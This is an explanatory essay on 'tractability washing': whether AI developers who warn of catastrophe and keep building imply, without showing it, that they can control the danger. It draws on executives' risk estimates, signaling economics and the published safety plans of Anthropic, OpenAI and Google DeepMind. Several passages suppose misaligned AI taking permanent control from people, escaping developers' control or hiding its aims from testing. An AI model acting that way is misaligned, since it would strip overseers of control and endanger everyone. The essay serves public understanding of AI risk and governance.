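# Tractability washing: do AI companies that warn of catastrophe and keep building mislead the public?

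## What the companies say, what they build, and what critics object to

The leaders of several companies that build advanced AI have said publicly that it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Their companies continue to build more powerful systems. "Tractability washing" is a name for one complaint about this, that a developer that admits a grave danger and keeps building implies that it can manage the danger, without having shown that it can. A problem is tractable to the extent that people can solve it with the methods, effort and time they have. The phrase "tractability washing" seems to have no established use, and critics usually make the argument in other words.

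The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI systems: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta. Critics have written most about Anthropic, whose chief executive and senior researchers have given numerical estimates of the danger.

Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Some speakers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly equal to humans across the board, which they expect to come first. The technical worry in both cases is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated training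 process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of internal numbers that determine a modern system's behaviour, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. A capable enough system with the wrong goals might permanently take control from people. Other warnings are about misuse, such as using AI to design a biological weapon.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gathered signatures for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability or date and does not specify what the signatories' own companies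 should do.

### The stated risks

Some people at the companies have since been more specific and given a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. No one calculates these figures from data. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts his own at 10 to 20 percent and told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is "just making a wild guess".

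The best-known number dates from 17 September 2025, when an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei replied that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). He defined neither outcome and set no time span, and because the two figures add up to 100 percent, they leave no room for an outcome in between. On another occasion, according to Scher and colleagues, he gave a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That description is a little more definite but still covers more than extinction.

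Musk's figure is less clear. Axios puts it as high as 20 percent, while *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists 10 to 30 percent. Neither gives a time span.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was much more exact in a September 2026 post supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He presented the belief as shared but the estimate as his own. Shendruk quotes the post correctly but a few lines later restates the figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The error may come from Coxon's own post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which referred to "the end of the decade".

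In Washington in July 2026, Altman put the chance of extinction very low but declined to name a percentage (Manzione, 2026, *Sam Altman sull'intelligenza artificiale, rischio estinzione molto basso ma senza percentuali*). He had earlier called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He sounded both worried and reassuring in a September 2026 interview, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), saying "we are just sailing in unknown waters" but also "It has all gone quite well so far".

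Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that AI is a "species-level transition" with "little margin for error", The Stanford Daily reported in *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). In October he called recent break-ins by AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, "early warning shots". He said later incidents could be major if companies and governments do not do more to secure these systems, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, would say only that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything further would be guessing, Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Legg, another co-founder, seems not to have given a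 recent figure publicly.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in Toronto that there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, opens with 50-50 odds over the next year or so. But Christiano's coin-flip estimate was separate from his 20 percent estimate. It applied to a world that builds AI as fast as it possibly can, and it had no deadline in the words Wilkins quotes.

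| Speaker | Date | Event and stated likelihood | Time span | Speaking for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly": 25% | None given | Himself, on stage as chief executive | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Original date not given; press reports of 2025 and 2026 | "Doom", undefined: up to 20%, or 10–30% | None given | Himself | Axios; Shendruk |
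| Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science at Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans: over 10% | Next decade | Himself ("I personally") | Shendruk |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | July 2026 | Human extinction: very low, no percentage | None given | Himself, as chief executive | Manzione |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Human extinction: "not zero" | None given | Herself, in a press interview | Royle |
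| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | 14 October 2026 | Major incidents involving AI agents: possible, no percentage | Next year or couple of years | Himself, as chair | The News International |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | Misaligned AI kills, enslaves or otherwise upends normal life: about 20% | One year | Himself | Wilkins |

Each percentage in the table is one person's estimate, and averaging them would make no sense because they describe different events. Christiano's includes collateral damage that Hubinger's excludes, and Amodei's could be almost anything very bad. Still, the numbers are high by any other industry's standards. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want an international halt to superintelligence, point out that nuclear regulators and others take stringent measures against risks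 hundreds of times less likely.

The companies' people are not outliers in their field either. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Other groups gave lower estimates. Shendruk cites a forecasting exercise, begun in late 2022, in which the most worried group, specialists in existential risk, gave a median estimate of 4.75 percent for extinction by 2100. Shendruk considers all such figures hunches expressed as percentages. That may well be right, but it weakens the charge of tractability washing less than one might expect. The charge concerns what people learn from a speaker who professes such a belief and then acts in a certain way, and it can apply even if the belief is only a sincere hunch.

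Meta is not in the table because this criticism applies only to companies whose leaders warn of grave danger, though other companies may be open to other criticism. Scribner reports that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and has since founded AMI Labs, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### What they build

In the interview about unknown waters, Altman also told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". One of them, Astra, was days from release. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in the same October week that Hassabis spoke of warning shots. When Hubinger's post appeared, Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

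The same leaders who warn of catastrophe and keep building have also asked for a slower pace across the industry. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American watchdog that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" but added that pacing does not mean stopping, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

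### The charge

Critics who object to this conduct rely on an argument with four links:

1. People at a company announce a high risk of catastrophe.
2. The company goes on building stronger systems.
3. The public and lawmakers conclude that the risk must be manageable, since people who thought otherwise would surely stop.
4. As a result, they do not ask whether anyone can manage it at all.

The companies' announcements and their continued AI development are on the record. Critics also make claims about what audiences conclude and what they then fail to ask, which evidence about the companies alone cannot establish. The charge of tractability washing does not require that anyone said anything false or meant to deceive.

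A remark by Altman illustrates the critics' objection. He told Axios that the pace would probably now depend on "how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". This is welcome as a promise of restraint, but it assumes that progress will come, whether quickly or slowly, and does not prompt listeners to consider what the company would do if it didn't.

A developer could answer the charge without stopping development by publicly giving good reasons to think the danger is manageable. MIRI demands roughly this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It complains that the companies present themselves as responsible and transparent managers of risk "without showing their work". It invites any company that thinks the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to put numbers on that belief, so that outsiders can criticise them. It predicts that the belief would hold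 up poorly under that criticism.

Others object to the tone of the companies' writing. Amodei has described AI as a quicker road to democracy and Enlightenment values. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this "a strange way to present the belief" for someone who sees a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that an article on aligning a future superintelligence by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mainly conveys that the company is treating its mission very responsibly. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", in a remark quoted by Zeteo.

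Most of these critics think superintelligence would probably be disastrous if anyone built it soon. Readers who don't share that view have reason to give less weight to the critics' confidence that the companies have no good answer, but the critics' request to see that answer is still reasonable.

Wilkins instead treats continued building as evidence that researchers do not mean their warnings. Wilkins asks why researchers like Christiano, if they truly believed them, would not spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. Someone persuaded by Wilkins discounts the warning, whereas the audience in the four-link argument believes it and trusts the company to cope.

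### Neighbouring complaints

The word "washing" comes from "greenwashing" and is also used to name several other charges against technology companies. AI washing, for example, means overstating how much AI a product contains, and is unrelated to catastrophe.

A closer term is safetywashing, which means presenting work as progress on safety when it is mostly progress in capability or publicity. *Beware safety-washing* gives the examples of a company choosing whichever approach to safety is convenient, or featuring its safety team in the media while giving the team little power. A related post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, uses "align-washing" for companies that advertise their alignment work to seem safety-conscious and so escape stricter rules. In all these cases something is wrong with the safety work or with how the company uses it. Tractability washing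 could occur even at a company whose safety research was excellent and honestly described, if that research fell well short of showing that the company could control what it was building. *Beware safety-washing* also includes the example of a company promoting the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy, whereas a developer accused of tractability washing has said that the worries are sound.

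A last group of critics thinks the warnings themselves are the problem. AlgorithmWatch, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from the harm their products do now. It adds that even the nuclear energy industry always played down its risks. Shendruk suspects something similar. This criticism is hostile to the same companies as the charge of tractability washing, but the two are in tension, because the charge has force only if the danger might be real. If talk of extinction is a marketing device, the public has little reason to worry about whether the companies can prevent it.

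## How carrying on can signal that the danger is manageable

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can judge whether the systems these companies plan to build will stay under control. But people can see what the companies do, and they assume the engineers know more than the public does. So they judge the danger by the companies' conduct, as a nervous passenger who knows nothing about turbulence watches the cabin crew. Economists would call this conduct a signal, an act or statement from which an audience infers what the sender knows or believes.

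When a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the company then trains a stronger model, the audience may reason that the danger is manageable. They assume that people at the company don't want to die or kill everyone else, and would stop if they thought they couldn't control what they were building. Since the developers haven't stopped, the audience concludes that they must have some reason to think they can control it.

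The weak step is "they would stop". It holds only if nothing but a belief that the danger is manageable would keep a developer going, and there are at least two other possible reasons. The developer may not believe its own risk estimate. Or it may believe the estimate and have little idea how to reduce the risk, but carry on because it thinks rivals would build the same thing anyway. An audience that settles on the wrong explanation will get a false idea of the danger, or of the prospects for controlling it, even if everything it was told was true.

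### Disbelief, confidence or competition

Many journalists disbelieve the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists what a developer could gain by spreading fear. Governments might regulate its competitors heavily, investors might conclude that anything so powerful must be worth a lot, and the company could present itself as the safe alternative to dangerous rivals.

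Those incentives are real, but they don't show that the fear is fake. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 percent or more. Alexander also cites a 62-page record of a discussion about superintelligence that Amodei took part in in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast interview, while employed at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

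This history refutes the theory that the companies invented the danger as a sales pitch. It doesn't prove that Amodei's current figure is his honest one, since people's beliefs can change once a fortune depends on them. It is also harder to rule out that he doubts the most extreme form of superintelligence, the kind that would build machinery around whole stars. The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* reports that several Anthropic employees confirmed he was less convinced of it than they were, though this evidence is second-hand and paraphrased. If the report is right, Amodei could sincerely warn of catastrophe while picturing something less powerful, and perhaps easier to control, than his staff do.

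An audience that catches a chief executive exaggerating learns about the executive, not the technology. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point at length. Whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on how a very capable machine would behave.

A developer that believes its number may carry on because it is confident that it can bring the risk down. This is the explanation that reassures people, but the developer could have a method that already works on weaker systems, expect to find one in time, or simply hope that the problem turns out to be easy. Outsiders can't tell which. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, writing for themselves in a series that MIRI publishes, complain that Anthropic has published no estimate of the risk its own work adds, set against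 the risk it removes, and that the company is "implicitly claiming understanding they do not in fact possess". Their complaint is about the impression that the company's documents leave, not about any particular false sentence.

The remaining explanation is competition. Some people at AI companies say openly that a race to the bottom is inevitable and that they might as well join in, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of the same supplement. Its example is Musk, who once warned that AI "is far more dangerous than nukes" and later started an AI company. Other developers make more careful versions of this argument, for instance that a cautious company at the front can do more good than one on the sidelines. Someone who reasons in any of these ways might carry on whether or not the problem is tractable, in which case an audience can learn very little about tractability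 from their decision to carry on.

### How far should the audience's belief move?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much an audience should learn from a company's decision to carry on. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Say that a member of the public starts out 50 percent confident that the problem is tractable. This person thinks that developers would carry on 90 percent of the time if it was tractable and 30 percent of the time if it wasn't. Then the developers carry on. The rule takes the chance that the problem is tractable and they carry on, and divides it by the total chance that they carry on:

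(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75 percent

Belief in tractability has gone from 50 to 75 percent, and nobody has presented any evidence about alignment.

Now suppose that competition is so strong that developers would carry on 85 percent of the time even if the problem were intractable. The probability that the problem is tractable, given that they carry on, becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425), or about 51 percent, so the audience should learn almost nothing from seeing them continue. The signal misleads people who underrate the pressure to continue. Someone who believes the figure is 30 percent when it is 85 percent ends up about 24 points too confident that the problem is tractable.

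Developers' ignorance has a similar effect. The calculation so far assumes that developers know whether the problem is tractable. If they judge this correctly only 70 percent of the time, and act on their judgement at the original rates of 90 and 30 percent, they will carry on 72 percent of the time when the problem is tractable and 48 percent when it isn't. Seeing them carry on should then raise the audience's belief to 60 percent.

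| Illustrative case | Carry on if tractable | Carry on if intractable | Belief after seeing them carry on | Belief after seeing them stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little pressure, developers know the answer | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Strong competition, developers know the answer | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Little pressure, developers right 70% of the time | 72% | 48% | 60% | 35% |

When competition is strong, the audience can't infer that the problem is hopeless either, because its estimate of the chance that the danger is manageable is back where it started, at 51 percent. A critic can reasonably say that in this case continued building reassures people without good reason, but the same calculation is no evidence that the companies will fail.

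The signal is more misleading when several companies carry on. Each does so partly because the others do, but an audience that sees five developers carry on may count them as five independent expert opinions. In the case with little pressure, five independent observations would raise belief in tractability from 50 percent to over 99 percent. The apparent consensus among experts may come mostly from the race between the companies.

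People also choose whether to take these jobs and whether to stay in them. Alexander lists several who left to warn about the danger, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. When the most pessimistic people leave, the company replaces them and continues. The public then sees the conduct of those who remain, who are likely to be more hopeful than the whole group of people who have studied the problem closely.

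### What talk is worth

A company loses nothing by stating a probability, and no outsider can check it. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines cheap talk as communication in which information is unverifiable and a speaker can lie without direct cost. It traces the approach to two groups of economists, one of them Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a well-informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. They prove that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges tend to be narrower when the two sides want similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, the two can share everything if their interests are identical and nothing useful if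 their interests are wholly opposed.

In a simplified version, the true danger from AI lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the value. The public wants its alarm to match the danger, but the company wants the alarm to be 0.1 lower. If the company named an exact figure, the public would suspect it of understating the danger. It can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The public responds to each with alarm at the middle of the range, 0.35 or 0.85. The company switches messages at a true danger of 0.7 because it would then want alarm of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. If the company wants the alarm to be 0.25 or more below the true danger, no message is credible.

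In this example a warning carries more information than a reassurance, because it places the danger above 0.7, in less than a third of the scale, while a reassurance places it anywhere below. So people are right to take notice when a company admits something it would rather they didn't worry about. If the company instead profits from alarm, the dividing line falls to 0.3 and a reassurance becomes more informative, since the public learns from a warning only that the danger is above 0.3. How much weight a warning deserves therefore depends partly on whether talk of extinction is marketing.

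AI companies probably have reasons both to stress the danger and to play it down, depending on the listener. Their staff share everyone's interest in staying alive, and a frightening product may excite some investors. But Collman, Rogero and Brewer think the companies are under strong pressure to play the danger down, because an honest accounting of the total risk would discourage investment and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. The companies' interests are clearer on tractability, since any company that wants permission to keep building would like people to think it can manage the danger.

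*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with exchanges in which the speaker has verifiable information and can withhold it but can't falsify it. A sensible listener then grows suspicious of whatever the speaker leaves out. If companies published their reasoning and estimates, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer ask, some of what they say would move from cheap talk towards verifiable information. A probability would still be a judgement, but outsiders could check the test results and arguments behind it.

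### Does carrying on cost anything?

If statements are easy to make whether or not they are true, actions may be better evidence. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the classic treatment, explains how an employer who can't observe workers' ability might infer it from their education. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't study if 2 − y* is less than 1. More productive workers will study if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups, even though education in this model doesn't make anyone more productive.

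The separation depends entirely on the difference in cost. Spence notes that if study cost both groups the same, everyone would invest in it the same way and the employer would learn nothing from a degree.

For continued building to work as a signal the way a degree does, it would have to be worse for a developer when the problem is intractable. It is worse in that the developer is heading for disaster, but that disaster would fall on everybody, lies in the future, and might come through a rival anyway. Investment, revenue and recruits arrive now, whether or not the problem is tractable. Developers have strong reasons to carry on in either case, so carrying on does little to show which case they are in. The second row of the table shows the same result.

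Employers in Spence's model can also correct their mistakes. They see how productive their hires are and adjust what they pay the next applicants. The public gets much weaker feedback about superintelligence. Small incidents offer some, but people would expect to see years without a catastrophe whether companies could manage the danger or just hadn't yet built the system that would escape their control. A mistaken belief about why developers carry on could therefore last a long time.

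Holding back is more informative, because it costs money and a developer with no worries would have little reason to do it. An October 2023 report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Anthropic, which delayed the release of its model Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product, and so accepted a cost it could not recover later. But outsiders may struggle to interpret even a delay. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists questions to ask about any such signal, including how easily a company could send it without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning changes with context or over time. For example, a company might say it postponed a launch for safety when in fact the product wasn't ready.

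Most companies both talk and act. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) analyses senders who combine statements they can make without penalty with messages that carry a penalty for misreporting. As that penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. By the same logic, a gesture that an insincere company could make with almost no loss to itself deserves little more weight than a press release.

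In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a related idea, the credibility-enhancing display. This is an act that would leave someone worse off if they didn't hold the belief they profess, so seeing it makes observers more likely to adopt that belief. For example, churchgoers who see their neighbours put money in the collection plate conclude that the neighbours really believe, and become more inclined to believe themselves. Unlike the employer in Spence's model, who learns something about the worker, the observer in Henrich's theory takes on the other person's belief, without necessarily working out anyone's incentives. Researchers have applied the theory mostly to religion, and applying it to AI companies is speculative.

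If it does extend, resigning is a display that supports the warning. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, and that Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Staying is also a display, and it is natural to take it as a sign that employees expect things to work out. Thousands of clever people have tied their careers to these companies, and they would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else.

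An AI researcher's decision to keep working is weaker evidence of safety than a pilot's decision to board a plane. Boarding gives the passengers good reason for confidence, because a pilot who expected a crash could stay on the ground. A researcher who expects extinction can't escape it by resigning. If other people build the dangerous system, the researcher still dies, having earned less in the meantime. Apart from a bad conscience, a frightened researcher therefore loses little more by staying than a confident one does, and some frightened researchers stay because they think they can help.

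### Why an admission can persuade more than a denial

Some of Anthropic's critics think that a company which admits the danger may do more harm to the case for stopping than people who deny it. They distinguish three groups: deniers, who dismiss the danger; gradualists, who accept some danger and want to proceed gradually with testing and research; and people who consider alignment so difficult that development has to stop. They place Anthropic among the gradualists, but say its actions are much closer to those of the deniers because it too is building towards superintelligence. In their view, most listeners can see through the claim that AI carries no danger, but the gradualist position seems credible to policymakers and to talented people choosing where to work, so it reaches people whom a denial would not.

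These critics call the position a mistake on technical grounds. They argue that AI will at some point become strong enough to overthrow people, who will get only one attempt at that transition. Testing can expose bad behaviour, and interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, may reveal hidden aims, but neither gives developers a way to build a system without those faults. The critics also worry that after a serious accident, when a halt would be politically possible, officials who had accepted the gradualist view might order more tests and let development continue.

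They concede, however, that Anthropic is honest, and guess that its people, for the most part, aren't consciously trying to deceive anyone. They also allow that its research might one day produce the evidence that leads to a pause. The lack of intent fits the economics of signaling. Spence observed that a person acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling", and a company that keeps building because it believes in its work needn't either. An audience can draw a false conclusion from conduct that nobody designed to mislead. Whether to call that deception is a separate question.

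The cheap-talk example partly supports the claim that admissions persuade better than denials. If alarm is bad for business, a company that says the danger is grave is speaking against its interest, and listeners should give its warning more credence. But they shouldn't extend that credence to the claim that gradual work will be enough, because the company benefits when people believe it. Candor about the danger doesn't guarantee that the company is right about the solution, or show that it can carry it out.

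The critics' conclusion also depends on their technical premise. If careful, gradual development can make superintelligence safe, a position that persuades policymakers of this helps them. The claim that policymakers find it persuasive is also only an impression so far, and confirming it would require evidence about actual audiences.

Defenders of the companies argue that silence would leave the public knowing less, which is a strong reply to the suggestion that admitting the danger is worse than denying it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a good example, although it is meant as criticism. Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in a 2015 blog post. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he didn't mention this threat and listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns. Lawmakers who relied on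 that list had less information about the danger than anyone who had read the blog post.

If a company keeps building but says nothing about the danger, its conduct still gives the public whatever reassurance it would have given anyway, and people lose a warning that might have made them look harder. In September 2026, by contrast, the public heard Anthropic staff say that AI could kill everyone, days after OpenAI's leaders had described it as speeding into a frightening, uncontrollable phase, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. People who heard these warnings could at least ask what the companies proposed to do about the danger.

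Critics could answer that a company which warns of the danger also becomes an authority on it, and that reporters may then ask the company what to do instead of asking independent scientists. That worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to ask companies to say more. A fuller warning would include how far the speaker thinks anyone can reduce the danger, and whether the company would carry on even if nobody could. Hubinger partly did this. According to the journalist Yashar Ali (2026), he followed his estimate of more than 10 percent by saying that Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem.

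## What the companies have said about whether the problem can be solved

If a company has said how tractable it thinks the problem is, the public doesn't have to infer its view from its conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published accounts of how hard they think it is to control a very capable AI, and some are more pessimistic than the charge of tractability washing would suggest. A text supports the charge if it conveys, without good reasons, that the danger is manageable. A text that openly leaves the question unsettled is evidence against the charge, but only weak evidence if hardly anyone outside the field reads it.

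### Two answers from 2023

The earliest and most candid company statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, which the company posted on its website in March 2023 because more people had begun to notice AI. One of the three main points in its summary is that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well.

Anthropic wrote that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and it described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the methods of 2023 are already largely enough. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains it to follow a set of written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially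 unsolvable problem" and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

Anthropic promised that if the pessimistic scenario proved true, it would gather evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. If the outlook were slightly less bleak, it might instead push for a halt while safety research caught up. It would act as though these scenarios might be true until it had enough evidence to rule them out.

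By publishing these three scenarios, Anthropic hardly kept people from asking whether anyone can solve the problem, but it left unclear what would settle the question. It gave no odds for the scenarios, although a footnote put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A developer could therefore build in good faith, pass every safety test, and still be in the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic named no test result that would make it sound the alarm, so outsiders can't tell whether the absence of an alarm means things are going well.

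Readers could also misunderstand Anthropic's choice of research. Anthropic concentrated on the intermediate scenario because safety research would make the most difference there, which is a sensible way to allocate effort but has no bearing on how likely the scenario is. Someone who sees a company working hard on the solvable version of a problem may well assume the company expects the problem to be solvable.

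OpenAI was blunter and more confident four months later. It wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that it had no way to control such a system. Its existing methods relied on people supervising AI, and people would not be able to supervise a system much smarter than themselves. Yet OpenAI also called the alignment of superintelligence "a tractable machine learning problem" and gave a new team four years to solve the core of the problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the deadline was mid-2027.

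OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align stronger systems step by step. The company said it was optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study much of the problem on existing models. It gave no odds and conceded that it might fail. In a footnote, it required that a solution come with evidence and arguments that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers.

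OpenAI used the word "tractable" in a paragraph asking machine-learning experts to apply for jobs, and recruiters rarely tell candidates that the work may be hopeless. But OpenAI published the announcement for anyone to read. The announcement comes close to what the critics describe, except that OpenAI stated that the problem was tractable instead of implying it. Promising early experiments are a reason to try, but they fall well short of showing that anyone can control a superintelligence.

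OpenAI's optimism also depended on what it called "a focused, concerted effort". It pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem, over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said that the team never got anything close to this and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

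In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They described relying more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment on the missing computing power.

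The end of the team weakens OpenAI's reassurance that a concerted effort could solve the problem, because, if Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not make the effort it had announced. The team's end is not evidence that the problem is intractable, since the team had only ten months and far fewer chips than OpenAI had promised.

### Plans that stop short of superintelligence

Google DeepMind set out its approach in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper of more than a hundred pages written mainly for other researchers. It describes the approach as "a roadmap rather than a solution", and its summary gives no odds of success. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, is a co-author.

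The paper plans for a system that would match or exceed 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves possible new risks from superintelligence to future work. Yet it identifies no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at the human level, and it describes the arrival of powerful systems by 2030 as plausible. The plan therefore covers the stage before the one that most of the extinction warnings are about, although the paper treats that later stage as a serious possibility.

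To justify planning one stage at a time, Shah and colleagues assume that general capability will not leap ahead unless the computing power and research effort behind it also grow a great deal. They call this approximate continuity. If it holds, developers can try their safety methods on each generation of systems and discover mistakes before the next one arrives. Shah and colleagues admit that their plan depends heavily on this assumption. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete, they think it very likely that they would have failed to foresee some major problem.

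The assumption doesn't limit how fast AI can improve in calendar time. Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that AI will automate AI research and set off a runaway acceleration. If, for example, automation squeezed five years' worth of research and computing into five months, each step in capability would be no bigger than before, but the safety team would have a twelfth of the time to examine it. Shah and colleagues respond that AI may have to take over more of the safety work, which helps only if people can trust the AI that does it.

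OpenAI has moved towards the same view. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it used to imagine AGI arriving at one discontinuous moment but no longer does. A gradual path makes the problem look more tractable because it gives developers a chance to correct their mistakes. That is a legitimate reason for optimism, as long as readers learn that the optimism depends on the path being gradual.

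Shah and colleagues make modest claims about the evidence available now, and a reader would be unlikely to conclude from them that Google DeepMind has the problem under control. They want developers to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. For current models, the argument can be that they are too weak to do severe harm, but Shah and colleagues warn that this may soon stop being true. A much stronger argument would rest on understanding a finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, and they write that the field is far from being able to make it.

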